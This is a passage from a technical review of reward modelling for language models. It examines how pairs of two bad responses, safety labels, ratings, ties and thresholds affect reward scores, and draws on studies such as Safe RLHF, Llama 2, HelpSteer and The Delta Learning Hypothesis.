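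The researchers then used the cost model in reinforcement learning, training a language model to maximise helpfulness while keeping its average cost below a limit. A multiplier on the cost rose when the average exceeded the limit and fell when it did not. Comparing the average with a limit requires a zero point, since otherwise an arbitrary offset would determine whether the language model met the limit.

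Over the three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. That drop reflects the whole procedure, including new prompts and data in each round, not just the loss. A limit on the average cost is also weaker than a limit on each response's cost. For example, nine responses at a cost of −1 and one at +8 average below zero.

Safety labels can provide the zero point, but a single experiment, with GPT-4 as the judge, suggests that comparisons add something the labels lack. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with a cost model trained on both labels and comparisons. This is probably because A and B have the same safety label, so training on labels alone does little to separate their scores. Adding comparisons teaches the cost model to score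 A as less harmful than B, which rewards the language model for moving from B to A even though A is still harmful.

### Llama 2's safety labels

Touvron and colleagues had a safety label for each response in their safety data. To test what these labels added, they trained the safety reward model with and without an auxiliary loss that teaches it to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones, so that a high score means safe.

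| Test | Without the extra loss | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order, one safe and one unsafe response | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Correct order, two safe responses | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Correct order, two unsafe responses | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe responses caught by a fixed threshold | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The threshold was a raw score of zero, which the logistic function maps to 0.5. Without the extra loss, the reward model ordered 93% of linking comparisons correctly but scored 27% of unsafe responses above the threshold. With the extra loss, that share fell to 9.6%, and the order of responses hardly changed.

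In these results, learning to order responses, which depends only on score gaps, is separate from learning how high their scores should be. Labels on single responses can move both scores in a both-bad pair below the threshold without making the model any better at deciding which response is worse. The extra loss didn't noticeably interfere with learning from the comparisons, since accuracy rose slightly on all three kinds of pair.

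However, some of the jump from 73.0% to 90.4% may come from lowering every score by the same amount, which would catch more unsafe responses but also reject more safe ones. Touvron and colleagues don't report how many safe responses fell below 0.5. A developer could have got that part of the gain by raising the threshold. The rest would come from aligning score levels across prompts, which changing the threshold can't do.

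For reinforcement learning, they chose a lower threshold of 0.15 to filter out unsafe responses. On their safety test data, 89% of the responses this threshold flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. Even with safety labels, they still had to trade off missing unsafe responses against flagging safe ones.

Touvron and colleagues also compared average scores with human ratings of single responses on a seven-point scale. They found good agreement for the safety and helpfulness reward models, and concluded that each score could be used on its own. But average scores over many prompts can rise steadily with the ratings even if each prompt has its own offset, so this test can't rule out the errors that matter for a threshold.

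### Can comparisons overrule the labels?

In a both-bad pair, the comparison and the safety label push the less harmful response's cost in opposite directions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a conflict can give a response a cost with the wrong sign. In its example, both responses are safe. One is very safe, with its cost held at −0.9, and labellers consistently judge the other slightly more harmful. The comparisons push the second response's cost up, while the safety labels push it down.

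For K responses, Pandit and colleagues count K(K − 1)/2 comparison terms and K label terms. With five responses, there are two comparison terms for every label term, and the best cost for the second response is about 0.1, which means "unsafe".

However, the loss in *Safe RLHF* adds a label term for each response in every comparison. The second response then has as many label terms as comparison terms, and its best cost is half of −0.9, or −0.45, which correctly means "safe". Even with two comparison terms per label term, its best cost is positive only if the very safe response is held at −0.9. Training would keep lowering the very safe response's cost, and once that falls below about −1.1, the second response's best cost is negative too.

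Another calculation in the same paper mixes up the labels. The costs are correctly ordered, at −0.92 for the safe response and 2.61 for the unsafe one, but the paper treats the safe response as the winner and reports a loss of 11.7 from the comparison. Dai and colleagues define the winner as the more harmful response, so the comparison contributes only −log σ(3.53), or 0.03. Even with the roles reversed, the formula gives 3.55, not 11.7. The example is therefore no evidence that the loss over-penalises safe responses.

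The point about counting does apply to a developer who labels each response once but compares it many times. In the mirror image of the example, B has a cost of 0.9 and the data contain about two comparisons for every label. The best cost for A is then −0.1, so A, the wrong dose with advice, counts as harmless. More training would raise B's cost and eventually bring A's above zero, but one pass through the data may not be enough.

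Pandit and colleagues also criticize the Safe RLHF cost model on empirical grounds that don't depend on this algebra. In their example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The model scored this harmless response at 0.80, or "unsafe". They think the model reacts to alarming words rather than meaning.

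Pandit and colleagues' replacement is a plain classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels, which scored the same response at 0.05. In best-of-n selection, they report more than 90% safe and helpful responses with their method, against about 55% with Safe RLHF. This seems to contradict Dai and colleagues' poor result with a classifier, but Pandit and colleagues also built a new training dataset and changed how the cost enters the selection, so their result doesn't establish that dropping the comparisons helped.

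### Ratings on a fixed scale

Labellers can also rate each response on a scale with defined steps. A reward model can then learn to predict the rating by regression, usually by minimising (r − rating)². Adding 2 to every score on the fever question would make each correct prediction wrong by 2, so the loss now determines the absolute level of the scores.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared regression with Bradley–Terry training on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4 and marked which of two responses was better and by how much. The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model in different ways and tested each version on RewardBench.

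The regression model chose the better response 93.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Weighting each pair's loss by the strength of the preference raised the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy to 92.7%. Training on ratings therefore gave the scores an absolute level without making the ranking noticeably worse.

Regression scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful, while the best Bradley–Terry model's scores ranged from −33.50 to 2.65 on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer can filter data with an absolute threshold on regression scores, but should use Bradley–Terry scores only to compare responses to the same prompt. This is stricter than the evidence from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who found that Bradley–Terry levels carry some information, but both studies agree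 that regression is better suited to a threshold.

Wang and colleagues built that best model by starting from the regression model, whose scores already had a meaningful level, and training it further with the weighted Bradley–Terry loss. Its accuracy rose to 93.7%, and then to 94.1% when they extended the change in its weights by a factor of about 1.5. The later training did not constrain the scores to stay between 0 and 4, and some ended up below −30. A developer who wants to keep a zero point has to keep the absolute labels in the loss, or at least recheck that point after training on comparisons.

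Ratings, however, are coarse and can miss differences between bad responses. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one response 45.5% of the time. Both wrong doses might well get a 0, and training only on ratings would then not teach the model to score A above B. Combining ratings with comparisons preserves this distinction.

### Bands for good, normal and bad

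*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines the two in a different way. Its reward model estimates a probability for each whole-number rating from 1 to 9 instead of giving a single score. The probability that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's:

P(A beats B) = Σ_s P(A has rating s) × P(B has a rating below s)

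When the model needs a single score, it uses the average rating.

A fixed range of ratings does not by itself supply a zero point. If B's rating is certainly 1, the formula gives P = 1 whether A's is certainly 2 or certainly 9. When B's rating is uncertain, training favours a higher rating for A. For example, if B's rating is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9, A wins with probability 8/9 if it is rated 9, but only 1/9 if it is rated 2. Training therefore tends to move the winner's rating towards the top of the scale, even when both responses are bad.

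The remedy is to label each response as good, normal or bad, and to reserve ratings 7–9 for good responses, 4–6 for normal ones and 1–3 for bad ones. For a pair labeled bad, the loss is the negative log of the probability that both ratings are between 1 and 3 and the preferred response's is higher. Suppose A is preferred, B's rating is certainly 1, and A's is equally likely to be 3 or 8. With the preference alone, the loss is zero because A always wins. With the two "bad" labels, only the 3 counts, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Training then moves A's probability from 8 to 3, and A still beats B.

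The researchers used the three bands to measure calibration error on RewardBench, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The error was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training on preferences and 5.2% after training with the band labels as well. In another test, experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. The model trained only on preferences scored most of the good ones above 5 and most of the bad ones below 5. Adding the band labels moved most of the good ones into 7–9 and most of the bad ones into 1–3. Such clear cases are the easiest for a threshold to separate, so the test provides little evidence about borderline responses.

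The labels had mixed effects on how the models ranked responses. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points on a benchmark of answers that a program can check, but fell on RewardBench for all four model sizes. The researchers suspect noisy labels, since a language model had assigned most of them with only simple manual correction.

When the training data combined careful human labels for role-playing conversations with an equal amount of general data without quality labels, the bands helped on every measure. One measure was how often the top-scoring response was not bad, on 500 questions with five to ten responses each. The rate was 54.3% for a Bradley–Terry model, 56.1% for the model with ratings from 1 to 9, and 59.3% with the band labels added. Even with the band labels, the top response was bad on about 41% of the questions. Some of those questions may have had only bad responses.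 A score tied to a band makes it possible to reject all the responses in such cases, which is the right action.

### Thresholds on gaps

Methods for graded preferences also use ordered labels and thresholds, but their thresholds apply to the gap between two scores rather than to each score. *Beyond Binary Preferences*, for example, trains on labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and learns thresholds that separate one grade from the next. If "slightly better" corresponds to a gap between 0.5 and 2, scores of 3 and 2 satisfy the label, and so do scores of −3 and −4. Adding the same offset to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, as it does in the plain Bradley–Terry model.

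One variant turns each grade into a probability, for example 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest, which makes the best score gaps 2.94 and 0.62. This solves a problem with both-bad pairs, because a single unopposed label no longer favours an infinite gap. But the developer still can't tell whether either response is acceptable.

### The question in psychology and market research

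Psychologists call this problem identifying the scale origin, as in the subtitle of Bockenholt's 2004 paper, *Comparative judgements as an alternative to ratings*. Bockenholt writes that a person may judge one item more positively than another without finding either attractive.

Louis Thurstone and Lyle Jones proposed a solution in 1957. They asked people to choose between single birthday presents, and also between one present and a bundle of two. If the value of a bundle is the sum of its parts, adding a constant c to the value of every present adds c to the single present and 2c to the bundle. The constant no longer cancels, so the choices determine it. This works for presents, but it is hard to see how to apply it to answers about a child's fever, since the value of two answers with wrong doses isn't the sum of their separate values.

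Market researchers have a more practical method called "dual response", which Jeff Brazell and colleagues studied in 2006. The respondent first picks the best of several products and then says whether they would buy any of them. For reward models, the equivalent is to ask which response is better and then whether that one is acceptable.

If the labeller rejects the better response, the worse one presumably fails too. Asking every labeller which response is better and whether that one is acceptable can then give both the order of a both-bad pair and a verdict on each response. With the outside option, most labellers would vote "neither" on answers A and B, and those votes would not record which answer was better.

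The two answers also fit together neatly in the mathematics. With the same Gumbel noise as in the outside-option model, which response comes out on top is independent of how good the top one is. The probability that a labeller prefers A and then rejects it is therefore a simple product:

P(A is better, but unacceptable) = σ(r_A − r_B) × 1 / (1 + e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

A higher score again means a better response. If both scores start at zero, one step of size 1 on this label raises A's score by 0.17 and lowers B's by 0.83. A second such step lowers A's score by 0.18, to just below zero, and further steps lower both scores.

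The method gives less information when the labeller accepts the better response, because the pair could be either two acceptable responses or a linking comparison between an acceptable response and an unacceptable one. Labelling both responses separately, as the crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* did, requires another judgement but removes that ambiguity.

### Disagreement and changing standards

The less labellers agree about a zero point, the less clear it is. Dai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers agreed 66.5% of the time on safety and 69.0% on helpfulness. When other labellers gave one overall preference that combined the two, agreement was 61.7%. Separating the questions evidently helped, but about a third of the safety judgements still conflicted. Whether a response near the boundary gets a positive or negative cost may therefore depend mainly on who labelled it.

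High agreement in a finished dataset can also be misleading. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected, agreement on preferences was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.84 after they kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed pairs on which even those differed widely. Such filtering removes careless answers but also honest disagreement, which is evidence that a response is close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable.

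A harsh labeller and a lenient one may order two responses identically, so comparisons cancel their difference in severity, just as they cancel a per-prompt offset. Absolute labels add information about how good each response is, but they also depend on the labeller's severity. Severity also changes over time, as it did among the voters on Chatbot Arena.

Mixing labels from different years therefore puts the zero point between the years' standards. Suppose a response is half a point above last year's boundary and half a point below this year's. If each year supplies the same number of labels, about half of them will call the response acceptable, and its score will be zero, which is wrong by either standard. A developer could keep the old comparisons, which remain useful, and collect a small set of new absolute labels to move the threshold. That is enough if labellers have become stricter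 about everything by the same amount. If they have become stricter about medical answers but not about train times, each kind of prompt needs its own correction.

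## Should pairs of two bad responses be kept in the training data?

A developer who has both-bad pairs but no absolute labels for the responses has to train on the pairs or throw them out. Wang and colleagues threw out the worst such pairs for HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators judged each pair, choosing either a winner or "Neither response is valid", and a single vote for "neither" removed the pair.

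The guidelines reserve the "neither" vote for responses "so bad that there is no point in identifying a winner". Annotators should choose it if neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer. If both responses could be better but have no critical error, annotators have to pick a winner. They also rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and a "neither" vote required a 1 or a 2 for both.

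This does not remove every both-bad pair. Under the guidelines, annotators must also pick a winner when one response is misleading and the other is completely wrong. In one example, two responses say who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, and the second names England. The first wins, though a strict reader would reject both.

The rule also lets the strictest annotator remove a pair that all the others would keep. If each annotator independently had a 10% chance of voting "neither" on a borderline pair, a panel of three would remove it 27% of the time and a panel of five would remove it 41% of the time.

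### What discarding loses

The fever question would not be in HelpSteer3-Preference, because its guidelines require annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and for unsafe content. A developer who collects such prompts and discards every pair of two bad responses could lose most of the data. Doing this with the electrocardiogram answers that Elhassan and colleagues studied would leave at most 21% of the pairs.

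The reward model has to score bad responses after training. If it was trained on few of them, it may score an unfamiliar kind of failure too high, and best-of-n will then select that failure whenever the language model produces it. Linking comparisons reduce this risk, since the loser in each one is a bad response, but they don't show which of two bad responses is worse or why. In the painkiller example, the reward model at first lowered a response's score for advising the user to see a doctor, and training on the both-bad pair corrected this.

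Discarding the "neither" votes also loses information. Each vote is an absolute judgement on two responses, and such judgements can set a zero point. The helpfulness ratings are also absolute judgements, so a developer who doubts the comparison could drop it and keep the ratings of 1 and 2 as labels for single responses. That would lose only the order of the two responses, which the annotators thought worthless.

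### Training on wrong answers only

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) were the first to test directly whether that order is useful. They chose four tasks where they could measure how wrong an answer was. In one, a language model looks for the shortest path through a network. If the shortest path has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11. The other tasks were knowledge puzzles with three blanks to fill, short biographies, and multiple-choice questions about common sense.

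Three language models wrote ten answers to each question. The researchers removed the correct answers, paired the wrong ones, and tried several ways of deciding which was less wrong. The average accuracy was 55.3%, only a little better than guessing. In the best method, GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept only the tenth of pairs with the largest differences in score. This method reached 70.9% accuracy, or 64.1% when they kept half the pairs.

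Judges were least accurate when comparing the worst answers. On the knowledge puzzles, their average accuracy was 63.6% when one answer had two more correct blanks than the other and 51.8% when it had one more. It was 46.3% when one answer had one correct blank and the other had none.

Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on 4,000 of these pairs at a time. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss with an implicit reward model's score:

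r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the language model writes response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before training, and β is a fixed number.

Although every training answer was wrong, the share of correct answers rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points across eight training set-ups and four tasks. The gain was 8.3 points for shortest paths, 5.3 for biographies, 3.2 for knowledge puzzles and 1.4 for common sense. The gains may differ because whatever makes a path less wrong, such as checking more routes, also helps the model find the right one, while learning which multiple-choice option is less wrong gives little help with the next question.

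On three of the tasks, Yao and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and on an equal mixture of these and pairs of two wrong answers. The table shows the share of correct answers in one set-up, where the training answers came from all three language models and GPT-4o's scores were used to determine which wrong answer was better.

| Training pairs | Knowledge puzzles | Common sense | Shortest path |
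|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 66.9% | 14.2% |
| Two wrong answers | 56.5% | 67.7% | 30.3% |
| Half of each kind | 71.1% | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| One right, one wrong | 78.7% | 71.1% | 26.8% |

The average gain was about 6 points from wrong answers alone, 10 from the mixture and 13 from pairs with a right answer. Almost all of the advantage of including right answers came from the knowledge puzzles. On shortest-path problems, wrong answers alone did at least as well. Each test set had only about 40 to 60 questions, though, so differences of a few points mean little.

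The method failed on two other tests. Accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, was 56.6% before training and between 54.8% and 56.5% afterwards. On SciBench, which has university-level science problems, it was 10.5% before and between 6.8% and 10.8% afterwards. Yao and colleagues describe these as subjects without a clear distinction between right and wrong. That description is a little odd, because both tests have correct answers. They lack a measure of how wrong a wrong answer is. Two wrong doses of a painkiller can at least be compared by their distance from the right one, but it is hard to say how much advice to see a doctor makes up for either. The medical result therefore suggests that training on answers A and B may not teach a model much.

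When the researchers labelled the pairs with their own measure of wrongness, so that every label was correct by that measure, the average gains were 4.1 and 4.9 points. GPT-4o's labels contained many errors, yet they gave gains of 6.0 and 7.0 points when the researchers kept only the pairs with the largest score differences. These larger gains are hard to explain. The model may learn more from a pair whose answers differ greatly than from a reliably labelled pair whose answers differ little, or some of the gain may not depend on which answer the label favours.

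### Direction without quality

Reversing the labels is a good way to check that second possibility. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) did this in a deliberately simple experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. A small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but using DPO to train it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two raised the average to 81.1. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and with three headings on both sides, it hardly changed.

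The label's direction clearly mattered, since the model learned to write more headings from examples that all had fewer than it usually wrote. It also turned nearly every word into a heading, because a preference for three headings over two contains no information about how many are too many.

In their main, more practical experiment, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open language model that had been trained to follow instructions but had not yet had preference training. For each prompt in an existing dataset, they generated one response from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and one from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. They labelled the larger model's response as the winner without using a judge. GPT-4o agreed with this rule on 80.5% of pairs.

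| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B preferred over Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B preferred over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The original data contained responses from much larger models, and GPT-4o chose the winners. The pairs made with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model matched its results, even though that model is only about as good as the starting model (57.5 on the same benchmarks).

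This is good evidence for keeping pairs of mediocre responses, but "weak" here means no better than the model in training, which is far from unacceptable. GPT-4o gave the winning Qwen responses an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original winners. The larger Qwen model solved 77.7% of the school mathematics problems in one of the benchmarks. If the training prompts had been like those problems, at most 22% of the pairs could have contained two wrong answers.

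The quality of the winners also seems to matter below some level. Winners from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than the starting model, helped less than expected from the difference in quality between winners and losers. Once the winners were about as good as the starting model, better ones added little.

Geng and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler learner, a linear classifier that assigns each example a label of 0 or 1. Two teachers label the examples, and training favours the more accurate teacher's label. Under mild conditions the student improves, even if it was already better than both teachers. For an example x, the update is proportional to

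(y_c − y_r) x

where y_c is the better teacher's label and y_r is the other's. The proof relies on the teachers' mistakes mostly pointing in different directions from the student's, so that the consistent part of the signal comes from the difference in accuracy.

However, the theorem does not cover both-bad pairs. With only two possible labels, two wrong labels are identical, so y_c − y_r is zero and the example has no effect. The student learns only from examples that one teacher gets right and the other gets wrong. The theorem shows that these noisy linking comparisons can be useful even when the label often favours the wrong answer.

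Both studies tune a language model directly, so neither tests a reward model's score levels. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so a language model can make A more likely only by making something else less likely. No one has to compare its scores with a threshold. If DPO moves probability from answer B to answer A, the parent is slightly better off. A reward model can learn the same preference and still score A above the right dose, or above the threshold for returning an answer. These experiments show that a language model can learn something useful from which of two bad answers is better, but they don't show that a reward model trained on the same comparisons would score either answer low enough to be rejected.

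### What decides the choice when both responses fail

Keeping a pair of bad responses makes sense only if the label reflects something worth learning. When two responses fail equally on what matters most, labellers have to choose on other grounds, possibly length or tone. Such choices also seem harder to predict. The Llama 2 safety reward model ordered two unsafe responses correctly only about 60% of the time.

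In Elhassan and colleagues' data, clinicians rated the answer they preferred no higher on accuracy than the other answer in 39.0% of comparisons. In 19.8%, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria they rated, which included clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty.

Something else decided the vote in those cases, and length is an obvious candidate because preferred answers tended to be longer. Longer answers also failed on harmlessness more often, in 49.7% of ratings compared with 22.6% for short answers. This doesn't show that length causes harm, since hard cases may well produce both longer answers and more failures. But a reward model that learned to favour length from these votes would favour answers that fail on harmlessness in about half of their ratings.

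A comparison between models gives similar evidence. Among short answers, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62. Among long answers, the correlation was 0.01. Both figures are rough because there were only about a dozen models, but they fit the idea that preference follows accuracy less closely where failures are common.

Not all of the other influences are superficial. Length, clarity and completeness overlap a great deal with accuracy and harmlessness as predictors of the clinicians' choices. On a scale where higher is better, the two groups scored 0.588 and 0.551 separately, but all the features together scored only 0.731. Completeness probably explains some of the overlap, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and less safe.

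Elhassan and colleagues do not report separate results for pairs in which both answers are unsafe, so we can't tell from their study whether clinicians rely more on length when both answers are dangerous. Their analysis of "co-failure" concerns single answers that fail on several criteria. The rating scale would also limit an analysis of unsafe pairs, because two answers that both get the lowest rating look equally harmful even if one is much worse.

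However, their way of correcting a leaderboard could also be useful for training data. When a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers reversed the preference. A developer with similar ratings could keep a both-bad pair when the ratings support the preference, reverse the preference when they contradict it, and drop the pair when they show no difference. Length alone would be a poor substitute for the ratings. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, choosing the longer of two wrong answers identified the less wrong one slightly less than half the time.

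### Counting "both bad" as a tie

Developers can also keep the pair but record no winner. HelpSteer3-Preference comes close to this by requiring annotators who vote "neither" to state in their written explanations that one response is as unhelpful as the other, which, taken literally, is a tie.

Tang and colleagues give some reason to be careful with ties. Draws made up roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in their three Chatbot Arena datasets, and their analysis treats all draws alike. Because "both are bad" votes are common on that site, the draws may include many of them.

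Pooling "both are bad" votes with ordinary ties could hide a pattern. Draws were 37% more likely than average on the easiest questions, presumably because both models got them right, but difficulty made no clear difference elsewhere. On hard questions, "both are bad" votes are probably more common and ordinary ties rarer. If the draws include both kinds, these effects could cancel out.

How a developer records the vote greatly affects a reward model. Suppose the model scores A at 0.5 and B at −0.5. The gap is correct, but both scores are far too high. The table shows how one training step of size 1 would change these scores if training could move them freely.

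| How the developer records the vote | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| Discards it | 0 | 0 |
| "A over B" | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| A tie, as one win and one loss | −0.46 | +0.46 |
| "Neither", with an outside option at zero | −0.51 | −0.19 |

Treating the vote as a tie raises the worse answer's score and pushes a correct gap between the two scores towards zero. Only the last method, which uses an outside option, lowers both scores. Discarding the vote does no damage, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that ignoring draws improved predictions, though they were rating whole models rather than single responses. But if the developer can use an outside option, discarding the vote loses the information that both responses are bad.

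### No experiment varies the share of both-bad pairs

No published experiment seems to have compared reward models trained on the same kind of data with different shares of pairs in which both responses are bad. The closest experiments sort pairs by how clear the preference is.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) divided a training set into ten parts by estimated preference strength and trained a reward model from scratch on each. The models trained on the weakest preferences were less accurate than guessing on new pairs, apparently because many of the labels were wrong. Those trained on data between the 20th and 40th percentiles were about 50% accurate, so they learned almost nothing from the labels. The remaining data worked well. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced a better language model when the reward model was trained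 only on clear, consistent preferences than when it was trained on the full dataset.

These results support removing pairs with wrong or unclear labels. Many pairs of two bad responses probably have such labels, but so do many pairs of two excellent responses. Neither study checked whether the responses were acceptable.

Two other experiments did sort pairs by quality, but they used DPO. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs whose winner had a quality score of at least 8 with pairs whose winner had 6 or less, keeping the differences between winners and losers similar. Training on the better pairs gave results 9.35 points higher overall, and 17.1 points higher on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests. This is the best experimental evidence for discarding low-quality pairs. *AIR* attributes the improvement to removing the noise that bad responses add, which would affect a reward model too. But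 DPO also teaches a language model what to write, so poor winners may harm it in a way they wouldn't harm a reward model, which only scores responses.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found almost no difference between training two language models on 2,000 pairs of good responses and training them on 2,000 pairs of bad ones. On a benchmark of general instructions, the bad pairs gave Llama 3 8B a slightly higher win rate (7.58% against 6.34%) and Mistral 7B a slightly lower one (1.93% against 2.42%). The test is weak because the two responses in each pair had identical quality scores, so the models could learn little from the labels in either case.

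The evidence from reward models therefore supports discarding unclear labels more than it supports discarding bad responses. If five labellers all prefer answer A because it tells the parent to see a doctor, the label is worth keeping, preferably with a second label recording that the dose is wrong. If they split three to two over the wording, the model learns little about quality from the pair. But dropping every such pair also has a drawback, because disagreement between labellers keeps the score gaps finite.
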